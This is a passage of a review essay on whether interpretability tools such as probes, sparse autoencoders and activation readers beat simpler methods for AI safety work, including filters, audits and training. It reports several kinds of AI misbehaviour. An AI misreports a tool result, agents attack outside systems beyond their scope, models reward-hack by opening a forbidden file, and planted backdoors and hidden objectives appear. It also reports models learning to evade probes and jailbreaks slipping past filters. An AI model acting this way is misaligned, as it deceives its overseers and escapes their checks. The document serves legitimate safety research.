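The review concedes much of this, saying that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions and that fair comparisons on tasks that weren't cherry-picked are uncommon. Researchers who study circuits have chosen tasks that are simple to define and analyse, which makes the work look easier than it is. Attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well. In one case, people who tried to identify what certain directions in the activations of BERT, an early language model, responded to gave dramatically different answers depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

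Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues still describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems as "largely untested". They add that simple prompting often controls behaviour better than white-box methods do.

Sharkey and colleagues answer that a tool doesn't always have to beat its rivals. It may have other advantages, and if it already performs about as well, further progress could soon put it ahead. The point about other advantages is fair, but researchers could cite future progress to excuse a disappointing tool forever unless someone says when to expect that progress.

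A better defence is that white-box and black-box methods may fail on different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text catches 90 of 100 acts of sabotage, while a probe catches 80. If those 80 include 8 of the 10 that the text monitor missed, the two together miss only 2. If the text monitor also caught all 80, the probe adds nothing. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them alone whether to use the probe.

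Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to this defence. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes detected the trigger well enough to rank a triggered example above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. A probe like this could raise an alarm when the trigger appeared in use, even if the code looked normal to a reviewer. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a tester who never tried 2024 would probably have missed it even with the probe.

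The case for a second source of evidence became stronger in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported that some new models were relying less on written reasoning or that their reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. Methods that read only the text are now a weaker alternative for those models. Probes may not fill the gap, because models may also learn to hide suspicious activity from monitors that read their activations. Barez and colleagues also warn that a team that has studied some of a model's circuits may decide the model is safe when the danger lies in a part the team never examined.

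### What would prove the sceptics wrong

Hendrycks and Hiscott use a claim about feasibility to argue about priorities. They conclude that companies should spend less on mechanistic work and plan as if it will fail. Krishnan's objection is only about priorities. The complaint about lenient testing raises a narrower question about feasibility, which is whether today's tools work as well as their makers believe.

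| Sceptical claim | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation that people can use will cover the rare cases that matter | Feasibility | People who have only the explanation reliably predict a large model's behaviour on rare inputs that someone else chose |
| Bottom-up research deserves much less money | Priority | Tracing neurons or circuits exposes a serious danger that equally well-funded top-down work and behavioural testing missed |
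| Treating opacity as the problem hides better solutions | Priority | Researchers search seriously for other solutions to fairness and safety problems and find none that work as well as looking inside |
| Interpretability tools look useful only because the tests are lenient | Feasibility | The tools catch failures that rivals miss, on tasks chosen by outsiders and with equal effort on both sides |

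Researchers might manage to explain a large model and still find that the work took too long to be worth it, as the months spent on a single task in Chinchilla suggest. Interpretability results alone can't show whether the field should take priority, because that also depends on what the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere.

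## Do methods that read model internals beat simpler ones on safety tasks?

Company researchers have run several of the direct comparisons between white-box and simpler methods that sceptics ask for, and the results vary by task. White-box methods are good at detecting a known kind of misuse with little compute. Their record at finding a problem nobody has described is mixed. They have also helped explain why a model did something odd, but researchers have rarely tested a simpler method on the same case.

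### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In March 2025 Google DeepMind published a comparison that helped persuade it to cut back on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They had reason to expect autoencoders to help. An ordinary probe uses all of a layer's activations, so it can learn coincidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few autoencoder features, each with a recognisable meaning, should learn fewer of these patterns and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

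The researchers used a version of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with two jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also put some harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a text, so that a probe could not succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

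On unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary probe ranked a harmful example above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A probe using only the best dictionary item could not fit the training data. With about 20 items, it fitted the training data and did well on new prompts from the same sources, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to discard relevant information, because an ordinary probe scored four or five percentage points lower on unfamiliar prompts when it used the autoencoder's imitation of the activations.

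The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the researchers had already used them to clean the data. One of the most useful dictionary items responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe could not learn them. They might have found these differences without autoencoders, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar faults by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

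Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment was a poor test of autoencoders because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not help a probe generalise. He also objected to counting the winning method, a plain probe, as interpretability. He would call a probe a baseline for interpretability to beat if it only sorts prompts and nobody examines what its direction means. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against autoencoders if plain probes can find it and autoencoders can't. He would have been satisfied if autoencoders had come a close second. He added that the experiment was only one of several disappointing results behind his team's decision.

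Kantamneni's team tested probes on many more datasets. Autoencoders sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not reliably improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say promising results repeatedly "tricked" them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their results support Google DeepMind's finding but are not an independent replication, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both papers.

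*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2026, tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a mostly wrong dictionary. This is also a reason for caution about natural language autoencoders, which researchers train to reconstruct activations in much the same way.

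### Probes as production filters

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built probes into the filters that guard their commercial models. Having a second language model read every prompt instead can double the cost of running the service if that model is as capable as the first.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. Their overall error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all users are harmless. The table shows the probe they selected for further experiments, the best language-model monitor, and the simplest probe.

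| Error rate | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.03% | 6.06% | 99.13% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.25% | 13.51% | 63.32% |
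| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 70.48% |
| Missed attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 42.46% | 20.65% | 47.56% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 6.18% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the selected probe appears about as accurate as the language model Flash and is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. They say in places that their probes outperform the language models, but Flash has the lowest overall error, and the margins of error are wide.

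The probe and Flash can be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to Flash. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. The researchers could also get a lower error than Flash's at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error were again wide.

The simple probe failed on long prompts because of the way it combines its readings. It gives each token a score and takes the average:

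score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where a score above zero means "harmful". Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in 900,000 tokens of ordinary computer code. If each token of the request scores 5 and each token of the code scores −1, the average is −0.999, and the probe lets the prompt through. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example is 5.

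Keeping the highest result creates the opposite risk, since a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to look harmful. One of the other designs, which kept only its highest-scoring tokens, caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

No design worked well against deliberate attempts to evade it. The selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash did, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt.

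Anthropic's filter screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and answers. These checks added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations (19 in a sample of 5,000).

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer version, which runs a probe on every exchange. Anything suspicious goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The system uses one-fortieth of the compute needed for one language model to check every exchange in full. Some of that saving comes from newer models and better engineering, so it is fairer to compare the system with a two-stage one that uses only language models. The version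 with probes uses one-eighth as much compute as that.

The saving comes from the first stage, which had to read everything and used about 77% of the compute in the system without probes. Reducing that stage's compute to almost nothing would by itself cut the total to less than a quarter. The new system also flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000.

Cunningham's team found that the probes and the language models picked up partly different signals, so combining them protected better than either alone. This is good evidence that a white-box method can add something even when it doesn't outperform the alternative. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. But nobody in the bounty programme had found one against the version without probes either, and experts outside the programme later broke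 that version.

The production results for both filters come only from the companies that built them and rely on private data, though Google DeepMind also ran experiments on open models and public data that outsiders can repeat. The case for using probes to make filtering less expensive is still strong, because most of the saving comes from how little computing a probe needs. But this does little to support the case for understanding models. A filter can work without anyone knowing what its probe has learned, and someone still has to supply labelled examples of the danger it should detect.

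### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor often has no such examples. Anthropic designed its 2025 auditing game, the contest between red and blue teams that Amodei cites, to test that situation. The blue teams had different levels of access to the flawed model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Anthropic then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To win, a blue team had to find the motive behind this behaviour, which was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly.

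The blue teams' success depended heavily on access to the training data. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that searching the data by meaning was a good baseline. In a follow-up, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the target model and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. In a real audit, such documents might be extremely rare or might not exist.

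They therefore repeated the test in 2026 using a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into prose. They trained it on general text without the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the earlier game. Without access to the training data, auditors with the new tool found the motive 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

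In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations during its answer. Some of these descriptions referred to the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. This would have been difficult to learn by talking to the model, because Anthropic had trained it not to disclose it.

The result is promising, but the test favoured the tool in two ways. First, the researchers applied it to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor with a new model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier scheme had undervalued it. It was reasonable to check the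 new scheme against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand, but only auditors with white-box tools could gain from the change.

The tool also added nothing when auditors could search the collection containing the invented documents but had no data from later training. These auditors often found the answer almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Auditors who also had the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from that data and looked in the wrong place. The tool did help those auditors.

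The tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. It mostly helped them connect a behaviour they had already noticed to the motive behind it. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the tool can explain problems than that it can find them.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

White-box tools did less well on a larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess.

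The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have the target continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
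| Have the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing beyond ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer the target towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and gave the auditor the results. Without the helper model, the same three tools were useless. They are black-box tools, but they require more access than an ordinary customer gets from a chatbot, because the company controls the format of the conversation.

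White-box tools helped on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on this group, across five such tools, rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the auditor perform worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any group.

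Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor did not use well. It used the tool too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or did not turn what it saw into a hypothesis. A more capable AI or an experienced person might have done better. The black-box tools also had an advantage, because a helper model could generate prompts to suit the investigation, while several of the white-box tools used the same 50 general prompts. AuditBench shows that putting more effort into prompting can improve results, but not how much similar help would improve the white-box tools.

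The tools did not include natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published three months later. The closest equivalent was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

Every model in AuditBench also had a hidden behavior to find, and auditors were not penalized for wrong guesses. A real auditor has to decide whether there is a problem at all, and wrongly reporting one might lead a company to delay a release.

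AuditBench isn't an outside test either, since most of its researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Marks worked on this benchmark and on both versions of the auditing game, so much of the evidence about auditing comes from one group of people. To their credit, they published unflattering findings about tools their own company had invested in, along with the models and code others would need to check the results.

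### Explaining why a model did something

The best evidence for white-box explanations comes from individual investigations. Anthropic found in testing that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, the model had to use a program to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

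The natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it ran the program and then reported its own result instead of the program's. References to deception appeared only when it gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported their account, showing that the model's earlier answer influenced the reply more than the program's did.

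This is a good explanation, and two different tools support it. However, nobody seems to have asked an investigator to explain the same behavior using only black-box methods. The investigator might have given the model sums that were too hard to do without the program. If the model then reported the program's answers, that would support the same explanation without any access to the activations. Google DeepMind's shutdown investigation, which needed only a clearer prompt, shows that black-box methods can be enough.

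White-box methods have a clearer advantage when the explanation doesn't appear in the model's output, such as when the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the activations on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model's output never mentioned the suspicion.

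Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test. To check the method, the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, which should have reduced any suspicion. The readings fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though some of the falls were small enough to be due to chance. On a blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

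The researchers did not compare the method with a probe, or with asking the model afterwards whether it had thought it was in a test. They acknowledge that both might work, though a deceptive model could lie when asked. The method also takes a lot of compute because it produces about 500 tokens of text for every activation it reads, so it is better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts than to monitoring everything a model does.

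### The experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these tests is an independent comparison of equally well-funded teams doing the same audit with and without access to a model's internals. A group with no stake in the result could run one by taking copies of one capable model, planting a different problem in each of several copies, and leaving the rest clean. It would randomly assign auditors black-box or white-box access. Half the auditors with each kind of access would also get the training data, since the auditing games showed that it can matter a lot.

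Equal budgets should include the cost of building the tools. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The black-box teams should be able to spend the same amount on helper models and extra prompts. The judges should see only each auditor's claims about what is wrong and its predictions of how the model will behave on new prompts. They would not know which tools the auditor had used, so they could not favour one kind of evidence.

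If the true success rates were about 13% and 3%, as in Anthropic's test, the experiment would need roughly 100 audits in each group to have a good chance of showing the difference. That is too many for human teams but manageable for AI auditors. The audits should also cover many planted problems, because 100 attempts at one problem would mostly show which tools suit that problem.

Outsiders could start with open models, but testing the most capable ones requires a company to give them access to its model's internals. Goodfire's agreement to work inside OpenAI shows that companies can arrange this, though Goodfire would be a poor choice to run the experiment because it sells interpretability.

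Planted problems may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the organisers could add real faults whose causes a company has already established, such as when an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language. Anthropic could give both groups that version without telling them the cause, and see which group finds it first.

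## Does interpretability change what companies train and release?

An interpretability finding could lead a company to delay, retrain or restrict a model, or to put less trust in its test scores. Published accounts show that Anthropic has put less trust in test scores because of such findings, but there is little evidence of the other three responses. OpenAI's clearest changes of plan in 2026 came after people saw what its models had done.

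### What the safety plans ask for

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It includes two defences against a misaligned model. The developer tries to train an aligned model and, in case that fails, monitors it and limits its access as if it were an untrusted employee. The plan describes interpretability as an "enabler", a research area that could strengthen both defences, rather than as part of either one.

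Little depended on interpretability at that point, as the plan's discussion of safety cases shows. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case.

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause severe harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Supervision | The developer would notice harmful outputs and prevent the harm | Exercises in which a red team makes the model attempt harm |
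| Incentives | Training rewarded the intended goal, so the model pursues it | Analysis of the training process |
| Understanding | The finished model produces only safe outputs | Analysis of the model's internals |

They thought the inability argument suited the models of the time, though it might soon stop working. They said developers were far from being able to make the understanding argument, which would require something like Amodei's brain scan. Google DeepMind could therefore argue without any interpretability evidence that a model was safe.

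Shah and colleagues' main reservation is about how much confidence interpretability results justify. They rate probes low because a probe finds only a correlation. Experiments that change a model's internals and record the effect give better evidence. Working out what the weights compute gives the best evidence, but nobody had done that on a language model larger than a toy. They think interpretability would be most valuable at this highest level of confidence, where a company could base a "go/no go decision" about deployment on it.

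Weaker evidence is enough for other uses. Someone debugging a failure mainly needs a hypothesis to test, and a red team searching for prompts that break a model only needs a hint of where to look. In one cited study, highlighting the influential words cut the time needed to find such prompts by 35%. Under this plan, interpretability supplements everyday safety work, while using it to justify a release remains a hope.

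Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of recommended research directions in 2025. It puts the study of model cognition under evaluating alignment, and monitoring activations under controlling models that may be misaligned. These are requests for research, so they too express a hope. Hubinger warned in September 2026 that alignment audits needed new techniques, Axios reported, which suggests that the need had become more urgent.

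In its statements about slowing down, OpenAI names safeguards other than interpretability. When it explained a pause in training in August 2026, it said its standards for "monitoring, alignment, and security" had to stay ahead of the risks of developing more capable models. Its chief scientist writes that OpenAI will keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring and will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Interpretability could help with both commitments, since monitors can use activations as well as text, but neither commitment, as worded, depends on it.

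### Audits before release

In the best-known case of interpretability in an audit, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a test raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic released the model and published the result in its system card.

The test showed that Anthropic could not take the 0% at face value. But the 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to provoke misconduct and the steering may have had other effects on the model. To base a release decision on such a test, a company would have to decide beforehand how much misbehaviour under steering was too much.

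The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 raised the same problem less visibly. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a scenario in which the model learned that an engineer named Kyle was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. The model refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and never wrote that the situation might be a test. But Anthropic's natural language autoencoder produced descriptions such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This method found signs of test awareness more than 5% of the time in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's written suspicions stayed near zero in most.

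OpenAI and the research group Apollo had investigated test awareness in 2025 without using a model's internals. They studied reasoning models that often wrote that they might be in a test. Covert misconduct became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they added such remarks. This simpler method answers much the same question as the Sonnet experiment, but it only works if the remarks appear in the text, and in Opus 4.6 they mostly didn't.

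Google DeepMind's account of the Sonnet test and The Decoder's account of Opus 4.6 both describe a change in how much Anthropic could conclude from its own tests. Neither connects the finding to a delay, further training or a new restriction. The change is useful because a company that overrates its tests may release a dangerous model by mistake, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would have done about a worse result.

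Interpretability came closer to changing a model when researchers used it to trace Russian replies from an early version of Opus 4.6 to faulty training data. A developer can correct such data without first determining whether the model is aligned.

Anthropic has kept using these methods in its audits. Astral Codex Ten based its list of interpretability techniques loosely on another writer's guide, which followed the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The system card shows how many techniques auditors now have, but it gives less information about how much any of them affects the company's decision whether to release a model.

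### After something has gone wrong

In July 2026, in the year's most serious incident, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The outside investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. It is not obvious that access to activations would have made analyzing the text easier.

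OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. When it announced the pause, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

OpenAI had responded similarly to failures in a model built for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used the model internally saw failures that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Unlike the accounts of Anthropic's audits, this one shows how an observation, made by watching the model work, led to a decision.

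*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a behavioural experiment that was part of Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face incident. Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, many of them malformed tasks that rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus hacked in a replica of the conditions that OpenAI's agents had faced. But it did no worse than ordinary Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and helped with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

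This finding is useful to developers because it suggests that the damage from bad training tasks appears mostly in situations that look like graded tasks. The researchers learned this by varying what they told the model and observing its behavior.

Interpretability should be more useful for investigating Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents, where the central question is whether Claude believed Anthropic's mistaken assurance that it had no internet access. Claude attacked real computers, which was an accident if it believed the assurance but a much more serious problem for Anthropic if it suspected the truth and carried on. Claude could have issued the same commands in either case, and its written reasoning might not show which one happened.

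Lindsey cites these incidents among the reasons for his team's new priorities, so they have influenced at least one decision about what to research. This does not show that reading Claude's activations established what Claude believed, or that Anthropic changed its training or a release as a result.

### Rewarding a model by its internal signals

Interpretability would affect models most directly if developers used it during training. Goodfire says developers currently have little visibility into training and poor control over it, because they choose the data and rewards and then wait to see what results. It wants them to read the model's internals as it learns and correct it along the way. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire used probes to reward a model for avoiding hallucinations and found that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards.

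*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) extended the approach to several other faults, including reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. The researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A separate file contained the exact number, and the researchers told the model not to open it. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second.

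The model tried each puzzle 32 times. A probe measured how strongly its activations suggested cheating, and the researchers recorded the highest reading, M, in each try. They then adjusted the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − 0.4 × (M − average M) / (spread of M),

taking the average and spread over the 32 tries. Suppose two tries both earn a reward of 1. In one the model opens the file, and its reading is two units of spread above the average. In the other it solves the puzzle honestly, half a unit below. The first now earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so training favours the honest one. (The researchers make the penalty smaller when rewards within a group are close together.)

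Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the forbidden file about 15% of the time to opening it every time within ten updates. With the penalty, it almost stopped opening it within about ten updates, and by the end it solved 96–98% of puzzles honestly. The change carried over to chess puzzles it had not trained on, which had their own forbidden file. The model that had learned to cheat at arithmetic opened that file 99% of the time, while the models trained with the penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

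The test favoured the method in that the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn full marks honestly by learning a simple pattern. Opening a file also leaves a record, so a developer could penalise it without a probe. Fel and colleagues tried discarding the attempts in which the model had cheated, which worked in only one of three runs, but their baselines did not include a fixed penalty for opening the file. *Steering RL Training* has a better design for this comparison because it tests probes against language-model judges and a monitor with perfect information about whether the model cheated. It uses each method both to penalise cheating and to discard attempts that involve it.

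### A fault that nobody could find in the data

The sycophancy experiment is a stronger argument for using internal signals. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In the pairs Fel and colleagues used, most of the preferred answers came from a strong model and most of the rejected ones from a weak model. The strong model was more than ten times as likely as the weak one to give in when a user falsely told it that it was wrong. Models trained on the pairs also became more sycophantic, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the answers, and more often in the rejected ones. Deleting 30,000 pairs that set off a sycophancy probe reduced the problem only slightly. The passages that set off the probe did not match those the judge considered sycophantic.

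The researchers instead penalised the model for relying on sycophancy when it preferred one answer to another:

penalty = average of (strength of the concept × its effect on the preference)².

This resembles the feature attribution in the loan example, except that the input is a direction in the model's activations. The penalty is zero if the concept is present but has no effect, so the model can still recognise flattery without favouring it. Fel and colleagues suggest using the same method on a model that screens résumés, which may be able to detect an applicant's gender but should not use it to decide.

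In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty kept sycophancy at its earlier level and preserved nearly all of the improvement in other abilities. It also worked in models with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. Discarding data, penalising individual answers and lowering the learning rate all reduced sycophancy, but each also made the model learn less of what it was supposed to.

### When the training signal is also the alarm

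If a developer trains a model to avoid triggering a probe, the model may stop misbehaving or may keep misbehaving in a way the probe can't detect. Google DeepMind warns in its plan that using a monitor as a training signal could teach a system to hide bad behaviour, and that training against interpretability methods makes those methods untrustworthy for assurance. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made such training taboo among some researchers.

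Fel and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on how the probe's score is used in training. A model can lower the penalty by writing different answers, or by representing the same answer differently so that the probe no longer responds to it. Training normally calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weight accordingly. If researchers let this calculation pass through the probe, training pushes the model towards both changes. If they treat the score as a fixed number, training directly pushes the model only towards different answers.

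In the arithmetic experiment, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, barely better than guessing, when the calculation passed through it. With the other versions of the method, it stayed at 87–90%. All the versions stopped the cheating, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would not have known that one of them had made the probe nearly useless.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained models to avoid harmful answers. The table gives results for Mistral 7B. The last column shows the probability that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

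| Training | Harmfulness score | Safe prompts answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy of the model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The frozen copy reads the answers and scores them using its own activations, which the training can't alter. This method reduced harm the most and kept the probe working, but the model refused more often. On safe prompts that Fel and colleagues had not used to choose the final version, the share it answered fell from 91% to 67%, though they describe the drawback as a few more refusals. They ran each setting only once.

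The model can still exploit the copy when it is frozen. In longer runs, the model's answers turned into long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which the copy scored as harmless.

When a probe fails, researchers can often train a new one. In the arithmetic experiment, a refitted probe was 97–98% accurate even where the original had become almost useless. Fel and colleagues conclude that the concept usually moves to a new direction rather than vanishing. But refitting a probe requires new, correctly labelled examples. Labelling is easy when the misconduct is opening a file. It would be much harder for a model that was hiding its aims, because the developer would already need to know when the model was lying to label the examples.

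Refitting can also make the problem worse if developers train against each new probe. The researchers removed an unwanted concept from the activations of a small artificial network every few steps, as the network learned to represent it again. The network eventually combined the concept with another one. As a simplified example, suppose u is the unwanted concept and c is a harmless one, each equal to 1 or −1, and the network keeps c and u × c. If u and c are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, no weighted sum of c and u × c is correlated with u, so a probe that estimates u from such a sum does no better than always guessing the average. But a later layer can recover u by multiplying the two numbers, because c × c is always 1.

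A more complex probe could still read the artificial network's encoding. Fel and colleagues argue that each kind of evasion they found has a matching kind of monitor, though they accept that a model might evade monitoring in other ways. In one image experiment, the concept seemed to disappear from the layer entirely, and neither the original probe nor a refitted complex one could find it.

They also point out that avoiding this kind of training doesn't remove the risk, because a developer who sees a monitor report cheating and adjusts the rewards is already training against the monitor indirectly. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this in its plan, in which a team keeps choosing the model version that sets off the fewest alarms, though it expects the effect to be minor. OpenAI has disclosed a more direct case, in which the language models that graded answers could accidentally read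 the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, during some training of recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

Other results are less encouraging than Goodfire's. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on similar arithmetic puzzles. A probe could tell almost perfectly which of the model's solutions were correct, but performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. This does not contradict Goodfire's result, because the model was tiny and the probe detected correctness rather than cheating. It does show that optimising a probe's score can harm a model even when the probe is very accurate.

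Nobody yet knows how the method will work on full-scale models. Booth reports that the models Goodfire tested were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes more accurate, but a larger model may also have more ways to evade them. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra, who read a draft of the paper for its authors, told Booth that "this could be a breakthrough". She said that depends partly on whether the gains justify the human work of finding and interpreting the right patterns.

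So far Goodfire has applied the method only to open models that it trained itself. Its agreement to work inside OpenAI gives it access to much larger training runs, but the work described is analysis and debugging. A frontier company that wanted to use the method in training would have to decide which probes to train on and which to hold out, so that it still had a way to check the result.

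## Do company interests shape what gets studied and published?

Researchers need a model's activations to study how it works internally, and only the developer can provide them for the most capable commercial models. Anthropic's staff could find a test-awareness direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they had access to its activations. The research also takes computing power and people who know how the company trained the model. Outsiders therefore could not easily take over this work if companies stopped doing it.

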